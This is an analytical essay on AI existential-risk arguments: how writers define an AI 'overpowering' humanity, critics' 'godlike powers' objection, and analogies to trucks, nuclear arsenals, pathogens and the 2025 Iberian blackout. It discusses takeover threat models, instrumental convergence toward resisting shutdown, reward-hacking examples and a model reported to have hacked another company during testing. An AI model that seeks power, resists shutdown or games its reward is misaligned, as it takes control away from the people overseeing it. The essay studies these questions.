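# What "overpower" and "godlike powers" mean in arguments about AI risk, and whether an AI must be smarter than humans to be dangerous

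## The argument in which these words appear

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI systems will drive humanity to extinction or permanently end human control over the future. Philosophers debated it long before today's chatbots existed, and by 2026 employees of leading AI companies were warning of it in public. People disagree widely about how likely it is. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a lead researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within a decade at more than 10%, according to CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*. In the same week the computer scientist Cal Newport (2026) answered in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that nobody knows how to build the machines these warnings describe, or whether they are possible.

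People who warn about AI risk claim that some future AI could "overpower" humanity, and critics often reply that they are crediting machines with "godlike powers". Both phrases belong to a longer argument, only part of which is about what an AI would be able to do.

### The argument in premise form

The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Bruce Rushing (2023), in *Robustness and Resource Control*, reduce the case to what they call the "Ur-argument". It has six named premises, here in paraphrase:

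1. Intelligence: people can build AI systems that have goals and are smarter than humans.
2. Capability: such systems would be extremely good at achieving their goals.
3. Power-seeking: natural pressures would lead them to gain power at human expense, unless safeguards stop this or their goals happen to fit human well-being.
4. Non-alignment: by default there will be no such safeguards and no such fit.
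5. Incentive: people will want to build these systems despite the risks.
6. Superiority: once the systems exist, it will be extraordinarily hard to stop them from gaining power and harming humanity.

The argument concludes that the result would be an existential catastrophe, with human flourishing much reduced at best. Its premises draw on the observation that humans evolved to control other animals, and not the reverse, mainly because of their intelligence. People who build something smarter than themselves may therefore lose control.

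Capability and Superiority contain the claim that an AI could overpower us, while Power-seeking and Non-alignment concern what the AI would aim at. A reader can accept either pair and reject the other. For example, someone may think that a very intelligent machine would be benign, but grant that no army could stop it if it were not. Another person may expect machines to be hostile but think that humans would defeat them.

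The Intelligence premise combines two properties, being smarter than humans and having goals. Katja Grace (2022) separates them in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, where her outline of the argument opens with the claim that superhuman systems are likely to be "goal-directed", and she then looks for weaknesses in it. The Ur-argument also assumes superhuman intelligence from its first line, which may be unnecessary. If a system could satisfy Capability and Superiority in some other way, for example by running in enormous numbers, the rest of the argument would still work.

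### Four terms

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal through a series of actions it chooses itself, whereas a simple chatbot only answers questions. Levinstein and Rushing define a goal-directed agent more strictly. It must plan, understand how its decisions affect the world, look beyond the present, adapt its methods when circumstances change, and keep fairly stable aims. Companies already deploy agents in the looser sense. CBS News cites an AI model that hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, during testing at OpenAI as a sign of how independently agents can act.

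Human-level AI can do roughly the intellectual work a person could do from a computer. It has no body, but like a remote worker, it can write, program, research, trade, negotiate and give instructions.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field. The idea goes back at least to the 1960s, when the mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that would surpass any human in all intellectual activities. Max Tegmark, an AI researcher at MIT, told CBS News that he would also count a massive cluster of AIs that together are smarter than all eight billion people. By that definition, a large enough group of cooperating AIs might qualify even if none of them was a genius, so it is unclear from the word alone whether the danger comes from how smart each AI is or from how many there are.

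Misalignment means that a system pursues something other than what its designers intended. Adam Bales, William D'Alessandro and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describe two ways this happens in reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts a system according to a score for its performance. First, the score may reward the wrong thing. One system, rewarded for points in a boat-racing game, learned to steer in circles collecting points without finishing the race. Second, the system may learn a habit that works in training but fails elsewhere. Another system learned to gather shields in a game with monsters, and kept gathering them after the researchers removed the monsters. Neither system was dangerous, but Bales and colleagues use them to show that a designer's good intentions do not guarantee the intended behaviour.

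### "Could" and "would"

The most direct statement that AI could overpower humanity is Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), which deliberately leaves out motives. Karnofsky asks readers to suppose that, "for some weird reason", humans keep designing AI systems that coordinate to overthrow humanity, and he considers only whether the attempt would succeed. By defeat he means that the machines could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone.

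Having an ability and using it are different things, in people as much as in machines. Levinstein and Rushing give the case of someone who could become king of the world and decides against it. Such a person is still powerful, they write, though less so than an actual king, who can direct the world's resources more easily. In the same way an AI might be able to overpower humanity and never try. The relation can be put as a product. Let A stand for "some AI is able to overpower humanity" and B for "it uses that ability". Then

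P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

If P(A) is close to zero, the product is small whatever motives machines have. This is why the charge of "godlike powers" matters so much to critics. If it holds, they can set aside the whole literature on AI goals. Likewise, a critic who could show that no AI would ever act against us would not need to dispute how powerful AI could be.

Karnofsky thinks the first factor should worry people even before they look at the second. He argues that very few things could end human civilisation if they "tried", so anyone about to create one should be asking why it would not be dangerous. This is a fair argument about where the burden of proof lies, but it can't be used to estimate the risk, because something that could destroy us may be quite safe if it has no tendency to do so.

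Whether AI would have such a tendency is disputed. The standard reason for expecting it is instrumental convergence, the thesis that certain subgoals help with almost any final goal. Bales and colleagues give the example of a system built to prove theorems, which could use money to hire assistants or buy computing time, and could not prove anything if it were switched off. A system with almost any goal would therefore have reason to acquire resources and resist shutdown. Bales and colleagues also collect replies to this argument. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow finds the thesis plausible for only some subgoals; Eric Drexler argues that developers can build advanced AI without goals of the relevant kind; Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon hold that an intellect rich enough to threaten humanity would also reflect on its aims and revise them. Levinstein and Rushing take a middle position. They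 expect a capable agent to prefer plans that survive surprises, as a traveller likes to have taxi money in case the bus breaks down, but they doubt that this must lead it to seize the resources on which humans depend. A machine whose goal is to calculate the digits of pi might do better by maintaining a healthy economy that supplies it with chips than by capturing the chip factories. They call themselves agnostic and estimate a 25% probability that an advanced system would pursue power in a way that threatens humanity's existence.

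We can consider the question of ability without settling that dispute, although the two are partly connected. Levinstein and Rushing point out that an agent can seek power in their sense only if it can judge how hard a plan is, work backwards from a goal and break it into steps, and that these same skills would make it effective once it acted. Its starting resources also matter, because a system with an internet connection and a bank account has options that an equally clever system without them lacks.

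### Where the two expressions come from

Believers in AI risk and sceptics have both used the word "overpower". Karnofsky writes of AIs that amass enough resources "to overpower human civilization", and BlueDot, a training organisation that assigns his essay as course reading, introduces it as an explanation of how advanced AI "might overpower humanity". A decade earlier, in about 2012, a sceptic writing as XiXiDu posted *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving* on LessWrong, the forum where much of the early debate took place. The post lists premises that he thought believers in AI risk needed but had not justified, including that running a simple algorithm fast would be "sufficient to outsmart and overpower humanity".

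He objected to what he called magic. He asked readers to imagine a hundred leading scientists and military strategists sent back to ancient Rome with machine guns. They would know vastly more than the Romans, he argued, but would still lose once the ammunition ran out, because making more takes an industrial civilisation. In the discussion below the post, another sceptic doubted that "godlike powers" could exist at all. Karnofsky, the best-known defender of the claim that AI could defeat us, was himself a critic at that time. His *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) set out objections to the case made by the organisation that then did most to promote the argument.

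Comparisons with gods are older than these threads. The AI researcher Hugo de Garis (1990), in *The 21st. Century Artilect*, wrote of machines that might turn themselves into "superbeings, beyond human comprehension". In a 2005 book and a later paper, both titled *The Artilect War*, he called them "godlike, massively intelligent machines" and compared their computing capacity with the brain's. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with about 10⁴ connections that signal at most about ten times a second, which gives 10¹⁶ bit operations a second. A computer the size of an asteroid that stored one bit on each atom might reach 10⁵², or 10³⁶ times as many. This comparison measures only switching speed, not intelligence or what such a machine could do to anyone. De Garis acknowledges that speed isn't enough when he adds that the machine would be godlike "if" neuroscience taught its builders how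 to make it intelligent. He used the word with both awe and dread. When he asked his audiences whether humanity should build such machines despite the danger of extermination, they usually split about evenly.

Ian Hogarth, an investor in AI companies, popularized the phrase "God-like AI" in an April 2023 essay in the Financial Times. He thought the usual abbreviation AGI, for artificial general intelligence, understated what it stood for. By "God-like AI" he meant a superintelligent computer that learns on its own, understands its surroundings without supervision and can transform the world. He called this "a force beyond our control or understanding" that might make the human race obsolete or destroy it. He wanted companies to slow down and governments to intervene, and he used the phrase to convey urgency. Some readers who shared his fears immediately complained that it gave critics an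 easy target.

Others have given the same warning without religious language. The *Superintelligence FAQ* quotes Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, who described superintelligent AI as "something approaching absolute power". Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that in 2026 Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned of losing control to a superintelligence "1,000 times smarter and more capable than humans in every field".

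A second group of writers sees such language as a reason to disbelieve the warnings. *AI Risks* (2023), an essay on the website of the security expert Bruce Schneier, describes the most prominent people giving these warnings as "deeply invested" in the idea that their creations will have no limits. James O'Sullivan's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025) argues that the prospect of a God-like machine is a story that serves the people who tell it, because it makes AI companies look like indispensable guardians and draws attention away from workers and others whom AI harms today. *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god* (2026), written by a University of Surrey academic for Live Science, says that AI needs electricity, cooling, chips, networks and technicians, and that in most scenarios the "supposedly omnipotent machine" stops when someone interrupts the supply.

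These objections target different parts of the argument. O'Sullivan's concerns who profits from the warning, and he could be right about that even if the warning were true. Newport disputes the Intelligence premise, since he denies that today's companies can create superintelligence. The point about electricity challenges Superiority, and of these objections it bears most directly on whether an AI could overpower us. But refuting the argument about a digital god refutes only one version of the claim. The Surrey academic acknowledges this when he says the systems that worry him most are "incomplete intelligences" with narrow objectives and access to critical infrastructure.

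### Three candidate sources of danger

Bales and colleagues list three things that could give AI the means to overpower humanity. The first is "supercapability", a term they prefer to superintelligence because the argument requires only very great ability at tasks that help in gaining power, such as developing weapons or running misinformation campaigns, and not a single general quality of mind. The second is "supernumerosity". Software is easy to copy, so a population of capable AIs could grow very large and might achieve things together that no single AI could. The third is that humans might voluntarily hand over power because the systems are useful, as when a military lets AI control its drones.

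With one adjustment, these correspond to the three explanations that the dispute over godlike powers does not rule out. Critics usually have superior intelligence in mind. Large numbers could make up for its absence, and so perhaps could a few particular skills, such as breaking into computers or designing pathogens, in a system that is otherwise no better than a competent person. Access differs from the other explanations because it depends on the system's surroundings, meaning the accounts, machines, networks and legal authority that people have connected to it. ITWeb's *We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype* (2026) bases its whole case on access, arguing that an unreliable system with access, authority and too little oversight can do major harm with no ambitions of its own. It is much harder to say whether access alone could ever be enough for an AI to defeat all of humanity.

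## What it means to overpower humanity

How hard it would be for an AI to overpower humanity depends partly on what counts as overpowering it. Killing ten million people is easier than killing everyone, and ruling the survivors of an attack is a different task from either. Writers on AI risk have proposed several definitions, and an argument that works with one may fail with another.

### Four definitions

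Karnofsky gives the most literal definition. In his Cold Takes essay, AI could overpower humanity if it could, if it tried, kill, enslave or forcibly contain all humans despite their combined resistance. He expressly excludes subtler harms, such as manipulating people or leaving them less informed, and also sets aside mass unemployment and propaganda. He considers these real concerns but thinks civilisation is robust, since it has come through world wars and huge changes in technology without getting very close to collapse.

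Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) defined a "decisive strategic advantage" as a lead in technology and other assets large enough for its holder to achieve "complete world domination". Whether someone has such a lead depends on what everyone else has at the time. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* gives the example of a technology that would have been enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 but might not be enough today. Similarly, an AI that could conquer the world of 2026 might fail against a later world with better defences, some of them run by other AIs.

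An AI could do terrible harm without taking over the world. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, therefore proposes a lower standard than world domination, a "major strategic advantage", which is enough to expose human society to a catastrophe with ten million or more deaths. He imagines two AIs that could each take over the world if they had long enough to prepare. The longer one waits, the more likely the other is to move first, so each has a reason to act early even if its chance of success is slim. An early attempt might kill hundreds of millions of people even if it failed.

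The AI researchers Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, offer a definition that mentions neither war nor rule. They call an AI system "prepotent" if deploying it would have two results:

1. It would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has done so far, agricultural and industrial revolutions included.
2. No group of humans alive at the time could stop or reverse the transformation, even if all of them suddenly agreed that they should.

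Changing only the form of the transformation does not count as stopping it. Critch and Krueger use "system" to mean any collection of automated decision-making units, whether or not the units cooperate. They deliberately avoid the concept of superintelligence because they think a system could become prepotent in other ways, for example by copying itself very fast.

A prepotent AI need not kill anyone. Critch and Krueger use a separate word, "unsurvivable", for AI whose deployment would create conditions in which the human species cannot live. They expect an arbitrarily chosen prepotent system to be unsurvivable, and argue that an arbitrarily chosen planet would kill us too. Humans need breathable air, liquid water, complicated food and a narrow range of temperatures, whereas machines can already work under the ocean and on Mars. Their argument assumes that nobody has designed the system with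 human needs in mind, and they acknowledge that the odds depend on how much effort people put into safety.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith writes about AI systems permanently disempowering roughly all of humanity. By power he means things, such as money or computing equipment, that help many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of objectives. At an earlier stage of his argument, AIs seek power in ways nobody intended and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage, but this would fall far short of overpowering humanity. People might respond by recalling products, passing laws or banning some systems, and Carlsmith does not think the AIs would be certain to win. He is concerned only with disempowerment that AIs impose on humanity. He says humanity might one day rightly choose to share power with them, but should do so deliberately.

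| Definition | Who loses | What they lose | Permanent? | Ability or event? | One AI or many? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky: defeat | All humans, fighting together | Life or freedom | Not specified | Ability | Either, though his main example has many that coordinate |
| Bostrom: decisive strategic advantage | Everyone except the holder | Control of the world | Not specified | Ability | One holder |
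| Critch and Krueger: prepotence | All humans, even if unanimous | The ability to stop a transformation of the Earth, which they may or may not survive | Yes | What deployment would cause | Either, cooperating or not |
| Carlsmith: disempowerment | Roughly all humans | Power, and possibly life | Yes | Event | Either |

### Why the differences matter

All four definitions concern humanity as a whole, but writers on international politics use similar words for the fate of a single state. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, for instance, is about how China would react if the United States alone developed superintelligence. In that paper, China is "near-totally disempowered" if the Communist Party has lost power entirely or the country is no longer a great power. By that standard, the Soviet Union was disempowered when it collapsed in 1991, though its people survived and other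 countries still governed themselves. So an AI that could bring down one government could not necessarily overpower humanity.

Karnofsky and Bostrom describe an ability that its holder may never use, while Carlsmith describes an event, so probabilities for the two are not interchangeable. In 2021 Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later he raised it to more than 10%. Since AIs would need the ability to disempower everyone before they could do it, his estimate implies that the chance of their having that ability by 2070 is at least as high, and it could be much higher. Prepotence is harder to classify, because it depends on what would happen if someone deployed the system. An AI that could remake the Earth but would leave it alone might be able to overpower us, even though it is not prepotent by the letter of the definition.

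What counts as trying to overpower humanity depends partly on how many AIs there are. Carlsmith observes that no single person or institution rules the world, yet chimpanzees have no power in it compared with humans. In the same way, many AIs that compete with one another might leave people powerless. In Karnofsky's scenario, by contrast, the AIs act together against humans. If the AIs never act together, there is no joint attempt whose success we could predict, so it is more useful to ask how much power humans would have left.

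### Power over people and power to act

Writers on AI takeover often argue at length that AIs could gain enormous power, but take it for granted that humans would lose theirs. The philosopher Adam Bales examines this assumption in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2025). He supposes for the sake of argument that AIs will acquire substantial power and will not care whether humans flourish, and asks whether humans would then be disempowered.

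Bales's answer depends on the kind of power involved. Power-over is the ability to make others do what they otherwise would not, and it need not harm them. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays in which position, with the players' consent and for the good of their careers. The coach has power over the players but does not disempower them. Bales calls power-over domination when it is illegitimate. One party can dominate another without giving an order, provided it could give one. He thinks capable AIs that ran the economy and the armed forces would plausibly dominate us in this sense however they behaved, so he concentrates on whether they would actively use their position.

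Power-to is the ability to carry out a broad range of actions. Bales focuses mainly on the part that lets people build a good life, by finding food and shelter, forming friendships and doing things they think worthwhile. He calls the loss of this capacity incapacitation. His remaining category is disenfranchisement, in which humans as a species no longer influence the direction of civilisation.

These forms of disempowerment can occur separately. Bales describes a future in which humans keep most of the Earth's resources and a flourishing society, while AIs take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation there. Humanity would have no say in most of what happened, but nobody's daily life would have to be worse. One reason he gives is that humans might have weapons destructive enough, and safe enough from a first strike, to make the Earth not worth fighting over. AIs could therefore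 disenfranchise humanity even if they couldn't defeat it without unacceptable losses.

### Whether AI's gain must be our loss

A simple argument would connect AI empowerment with human disempowerment:

1. Whenever one party gains power, another loses it.
2. AI systems will gain power.
3. Therefore others, probably including humans, will lose it.

Bales shows that this argument uses "power" in two senses: domination, and "power-to", the ability to reach one's own goals. Premise 1 is true of domination, because nobody can dominate unless there is someone to dominate, but it is false of power-to. A researcher who discovers a cure for cancer may become rich and so be able to do more, but the patients can do more as well. Premise 2 is about power-to, because the usual reason for believing it, instrumental convergence, concerns what helps an agent reach its own goals. The conclusion doesn't follow,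 because the premises are true of different kinds of power.

The mathematical work on this subject has a similar gap. In a leading theorem, Alexander Turner and colleagues prove, roughly, that most of the goals one could give an agent favour keeping its options open, and hence avoiding shutdown. In their model, an agent has more power when it is better placed to achieve its goals. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) points out that this matches none of Bales's three notions of disempowerment. An agent could seek power in Turner's sense to benefit humanity, save the whales or drink green tea. We would need a further argument to show that anybody else loses when an agent gains this kind of power.

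Bales gives two such arguments. One is that people can do useful work for an AI and can also threaten it, by trying to shut it down or by building a rival, so an AI with goals would have reasons to control them. This holds only within a range of ability that Bales calls the "Goldilocks zone", because a weaker AI could not control us and a much stronger one would have little use for our labour and little to fear from us. If AI improves gradually, it will presumably pass through this zone. Bales also considers that the zone may not exist, because any system capable of controlling humans would already be too capable to need them.

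Even within the zone, force might be a poor way for an AI to achieve its goals. War harms even the victor, and countries often do better by trading. An AI that attacked people would risk retaliation from humans who had their own AIs and might ally with its rivals. According to research on human conflict that Bales cites, trade between two countries makes war between them less likely, but trade with many partners can make it more likely, because each country then depends less on any one of the others. If the same is true of AI, trade would protect us best in a world with a single advanced AI, but we would then have no rival AI to ally with.

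The other argument is about resources, and it does not need a Goldilocks zone. An AI might take land, energy or minerals that people need, or alter the environment to suit its projects, without giving any human an order. How much it would take depends on its goals. Bales compares two stock-trading systems. One must give advice on a particular trade within the next minute, and needs few resources. The other must make as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how, and could always use more. A large population of AIs with modest needs might also leave people with too little, as a plague of locusts strips an area of vegetation.

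Bales concludes that AI could disempower humans in various ways, but that the most radical of these would require AI to become extremely powerful. He lists ten claims that would support a prediction of radical disempowerment, not all of which have to be true. Several concern AIs' goals. Those most directly about ability match the three sources of danger in his earlier survey with colleagues: great capability, large numbers and power that humans hand over. He grants that the case for human disempowerment is relatively strong if the assumptions of Bostrom and of Eliezer Yudkowsky, another prominent proponent of AI risk, are correct. But he finds the existing arguments for those assumptions speculative and regards the matter as unsettled.

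This conclusion implies that AIs would have to control a great deal to overpower humanity, but not that each of them would have to be exceptionally clever. Bales counts money, technology and anything else that helps an agent get things done as power, and a system could acquire these without being a genius if enough people gave them to it.

### Five hard cases

A nuclear arsenal has no goals of its own, so its power belongs to whoever can launch it, and that person may be of ordinary intelligence. Sotala observes that anyone authorised to control a nuclear power's arsenal could start a third world war. This meets his standard for a major strategic advantage, since such a war could kill far more than ten million people. It does not amount to world domination, because other nuclear states could strike back. *Decisive strategic advantage* says that domination may be much harder to achieve than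 destruction, and may require safety from every existing or future attack.

The closest historical test came between 1945 and 1949, when only the United States had nuclear weapons. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* imagines a superintelligent machine in the same position. It cites Bostrom's view that many of the factors that stop humans from exploiting such an advantage would not apply to a machine. People, for example, are wary of staking everything they own on an even chance of doubling it. But restraint only partly explains why the United States did not use its monopoly to take over the world. It had few bombs at first, and the Soviet Union had just survived an invasion that killed more than twenty million of its people. Destroying several Soviet cities would not obviously have given the United States control of the world.

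An AI might be harder than a state to deter with the threat of mutual destruction. A state has cities to lose, but Carlsmith notes that an AI may lack the "return address" that retaliation requires and could keep backup copies of itself.

An engineered virus might in principle kill everyone, although it has no intelligence. Critch and Krueger use this as a model for one kind of prepotent AI. A virus can kill a large animal without being cleverer than it, because the virus only has to solve the narrow problem of getting past the immune system. An AI that copied itself and consumed resources too quickly for people to intervene would be dangerous for the same reason.

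Carlsmith distinguishes such cases from the AIs that worry him most. He says nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but is not trying to spread. He considers pathogens and computer viruses a closer analogy to power-seeking AI, but they too lack the relevant kind of agency. A virus may mutate after people develop a vaccine, but it cannot predict the vaccine or sabotage the laboratory. The words "if one tried" therefore apply to the person who releases the virus. Someone with a sufficiently contagious and lethal virus would satisfy Karnofsky's definition of being able to defeat us all, even if the virus killed him too.

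Dictators subjugate millions of people whom they could never beat in a fight, because soldiers and officials obey them and their opponents cannot easily organise. If everyone in the country, guards included, agreed to stop obeying, the regime would end. A dictator therefore fails the test of unanimous opposition that Critch and Krueger set for prepotence, and does not overpower the population in Karnofsky's sense either. An AI that ruled through human followers would be in the same position until it had weapons or robots that worked without them. It could still make life miserable for nearly everyone, so the strict definition leaves out some outcomes we would very much want to avoid.

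Under Bales's categories, a human dictator of the whole world would dominate everyone else but would not disenfranchise humanity as a species, because a human would still be making the decisions. Whether losing power to a machine is worse than losing it to a tyrant is a separate question. Bales says that a cruel dictator losing control of society is different from people losing democratic control of it.

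Suppose an AI can release a virus that kills everyone, but runs on computers that depend on human technicians and a working power grid. It could defeat us by Karnofsky's definition, because killing everyone is enough to meet it. If its deployment led to such an attack, it would also be prepotent, since nobody could reverse the result. But it would not have a decisive strategic advantage, because its computers would fail soon after everyone died, leaving it unable to dominate the world.

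Destroying humanity and replacing it thus require different abilities. One terrible enough weapon might be enough to destroy us. To replace us, an AI would also have to keep power stations running, mine and refine raw materials, manufacture chips, and repair the machines that do all this. Carlsmith mentions several obstacles: chip factories cost billions of dollars, some research needs laboratories and physical experiments, and the world's infrastructure is suited to humans. But he expects automation to make the task easier, because an AI could take over an automated factory more easily than one that needs workers.

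An AI that could not yet manage without people would have a reason to subjugate them instead of killing them. This is the situation in Bales's Goldilocks zone, where the AI is strong enough to control humans but still benefits from their work. Carlsmith lists payment, promises, persuasion and threats as ways it might obtain their labour. But an AI that was indifferent to its own survival, or misjudged how much it depended on people, might kill them anyway. The objection that AI needs electricity, chips and technicians is therefore a better reply to the claim that AI could replace humanity than to the claim that it could destroy humanity. People might still prevent an attack by cutting the power, but only if they recognised the danger in time.

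**AIs might outcompete humans without using force.** Carlsmith thinks AIs could gain power largely by peaceful means, such as selling valuable goods and services. In one of Sotala's scenarios, companies, governments and individuals hand over more and more functions to AI systems until they depend on them. They know this is risky, but it is profitable and they like what the systems provide. Karnofsky would not call this defeat if people could still take back control. Critch and Krueger allow for an "extinctive" AI, which leads humanity to extinction although people could save themselves at every point and do not.

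Humanity might lose the chance to take back control. People who rely on AIs for food, money and defence cannot easily switch them all off, even if they all agree to. If the dependence became deep enough, the AIs would be able to overpower humanity without having used force to get there.

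## How an AI differs from a truck, a power grid or a company

Critics ask why anyone should expect a powerful AI to take over the world. Trucks are stronger than people, calculators are better at arithmetic, and millions of lives depend on the electricity grid, yet none of these has taken over.

### Trucks, calculators and superior software

In Mind Matters' *Machines cannot take over*, the computer scientist Robert J. Marks says that a bigger computer would be like a bigger truck, because a truck can only haul things and a computer can only calculate. He appeals to the Church–Turing thesis, which implies that the simple imaginary machine Alan Turing described in the 1930s could in principle do anything that today's fastest computers do. Computers have become much faster, but Marks thinks their fundamental limits are the same.

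He could be right about those limits, but the comparison could still mislead us. The thesis concerns what a machine can compute with unlimited time. Speed matters in a contest, because a machine that needs a thousand years to choose its move will lose. A truck also has one function, whereas the same computer can forecast the weather, play chess or write a letter, depending on its program. Saying that it only calculates doesn't tell us how much it could achieve by calculating. If planning or persuasion requires more than calculation, the Intelligence premise of the Ur-argument may be false, but the comparison with trucks doesn't show that either one does.

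AISafety.info, a website that publishes introductions to AI risk, argues that because people have built bulldozers stronger than themselves and airplanes faster than themselves, they can probably build something better than themselves at solving problems in general. This is a reasonable reply to anyone who thinks human intelligence is the highest possible, but it doesn't show that such a machine would be dangerous, since we control bulldozers and airplanes.

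In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019) lists arguments from AI researchers that he thinks hardly deserve an answer. One is that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world, so there is no reason to worry about superhuman AI. Another is that no machine has ever killed millions of people, so none will.

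As the calculator argument shows, a machine can be superhuman at a single task without gaining any power over us. But a calculator adds up the numbers someone enters and then stops, so it is weak evidence about a system that works out how to reach a goal and acts on the result. The argument from history depends on future machines resembling past ones in the ways that matter. By the same reasoning, someone in July 1945 could have concluded that no single bomb would ever destroy a city.

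A better version of the objection concerns software that makes decisions. *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* (2024), by the research group AI Impacts, describes how humans might lose control of the future. AI systems become much better than people at making decisions, so people hand most decisions over to them. The systems also manipulate the situation to make decisions that nobody gave them. The main counterargument the paper lists is that having far superior software does not generally seem to disempower people, even if the software makes many "decisions" while carrying out their will. For example, a driver who lets a navigation app choose every turn still decides where to go.

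This is good evidence that people can delegate a great deal and remain in charge, but weaker evidence about software that makes decisions nobody delegated, because navigation apps don't do that. Drivers can also easily tell whether the app has worked. AI Impacts quotes the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who imagines an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. Many adults want the job, and the child cannot tell from interviews or trial work which of them are honest. People might be in the child's position if they had to judge software that understood its work much better than they did.

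### What "powerful" means

In the objection about trucks and grids, "powerful" has more than one meaning. A truck is powerful because it exerts a large force, and a calculator might be called powerful because it performs well at its task. A grid is powerful in the sense that society would be in serious trouble without it. When people fear that an AI will be powerful enough to overpower us, they mean that it could prevail against resistance. The objection can be put like this:

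1. Trucks, calculators and power grids are more powerful than people, but they have not overpowered us.
2. An advanced AI would be another powerful machine.
3. Therefore an advanced AI would not overpower us.

Premise 1 is true only if "powerful" refers to strength, performance or importance. No truck can prevail against people determined to stop it, since they can take away the key. So the safety of trucks is not evidence about a machine that could prevail. People who warn about AI can make the same mistake in reverse. Even if an AI did better than humans in every examination, or the economy depended on it, we would still need an argument that it could win a conflict with us.

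Four questions help to separate things that could themselves be our opponents from things that an opponent could use.

| | Does it choose actions towards a goal? | Does it adapt when opposed? | Can it run without human cooperation? | Can it grow or copy itself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | No, the driver does | No | No | No |
| Truck fleet | No, its managers and drivers do | Only through its staff | No | No, someone must buy more trucks |
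| Power grid | No, though it has automatic controls | No, though it reacts to faults | Only briefly | No |
| Nuclear arsenal | No, its commanders do | Only through its commanders | No | No |
| Pathogen | No | Yes, by mutation and without foresight | Yes, though it needs human bodies | Yes |
| Large company | Yes, through its people | Yes | No | It can grow, but cannot copy its staff |
| AI agent | Yes | Yes, as far as its abilities allow | For a while, but people supply its electricity and repairs | Yes, if it can reach its own files and enough computers |

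The nuclear arsenal has nearly the same answers as the truck, although it could destroy whole cities, so the table does not measure how much damage something can do. An arsenal is dangerous because of the people who control it. Mind Matters similarly argues that the real concern with AI is what the owners of the machines will do with them.

Unlike a truck, a pathogen can keep spreading after the person who released it has lost control or died. It needs human bodies to spread, but people don't have to consent. Pathogens and computer viruses copy themselves, so they are more like the AIs that worry Carlsmith than trucks are.

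Some machines are partway between a truck and an AI agent. Carlsmith thinks that some self-driving cars, unlike a thermostat, use a model of the world to plan how to meet an objective. But he doubts that they have strategic awareness. A system with strategic awareness could predict, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it gained more computing power or resisted being switched off, and it would use these predictions in its plans. A self-driving truck's model covers roads and other vehicles, so the truck can steer around an obstacle. But its plans can't take into account that its owner might sell it, or that it could travel further if it controlled a petrol station.

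Perhaps the clearest difference between an AI agent and a truck is how easily the AI can be copied. To double a fleet of trucks, someone has to build and buy just as many more. An AI is software, and AISafety.info points out that the computing power used to train a model is enough to run many copies of it. The AI would still need access to that computing power, which its owners may not give it.

An AI agent could have all the properties in the table and still be harmless because it was incompetent. Many people choose goals, adapt to opposition and need little help, but still fail. The table shows only that AI agents aren't necessarily safe just because trucks are.

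### The Iberian blackout

Something with no goals or intelligence can still do harm on a huge scale. On 28 April 2025, a blackout left 60 million people in Spain and Portugal without power (Pacheco, 2025, *Obsolete electricity grid triggered blackout in Portugal and Spain, experts reveal*). It was Europe's most severe blackout in more than twenty years, according to *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), a summary of the official investigation by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators.

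The immediate problem was excessive voltage, which causes power plants to disconnect to protect their equipment. Many of the Spanish plants had also been holding the voltage down by absorbing reactive power, which flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. When one of them disconnected, the voltage rose further and other plants became more likely to disconnect. There was also very little room for error. Spain allowed its main transmission network to operate at up to 435 kilovolts, and Meyer-Tien's *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage* notes that generators could switch off at 435 or 440.

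According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), the grid lost 355 megawatts of generation in Granada at 12:32:57, another 727 megawatts in Badajoz nineteen seconds later, and 928 megawatts across several provinces one second after that. These losses totaled about 2,000 megawatts, or 8% of the 25,638 megawatts of demand that Digital Substation gives for Spain. By 12:33:21, all the alternating-current lines from Spain to France and Morocco had disconnected.

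The grid's automatic defences cut off some customers to protect the supply to the rest. This helps when there is too little generation, but it doesn't fix excessive voltage. Operators had other equipment that could have lowered the voltage, but they had to connect it by hand and did not have time.

*Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* mentions eight reported deaths, but the total may have been higher. *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (2025) estimates that 147 more people than expected died in Spain over three days, with a 95% confidence interval from −35 to 330, so the true figure could be zero or several hundred. Either would be tiny compared with the number of people who lost power, mainly because the outage was short.

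To restore power after the blackout, operators used hydroelectric plants and help from France and Morocco, according to a 2025 report by the German university FAU. By 15:30 that day they had restarted eight separate parts of the Spanish grid, according to Power Peak Digest. Some of their first attempts failed and some lines disconnected repeatedly, but they could keep trying. Portugal's supply was back at 00:22 the next morning and Spain's at 04:00, almost sixteen hours after the blackout began.

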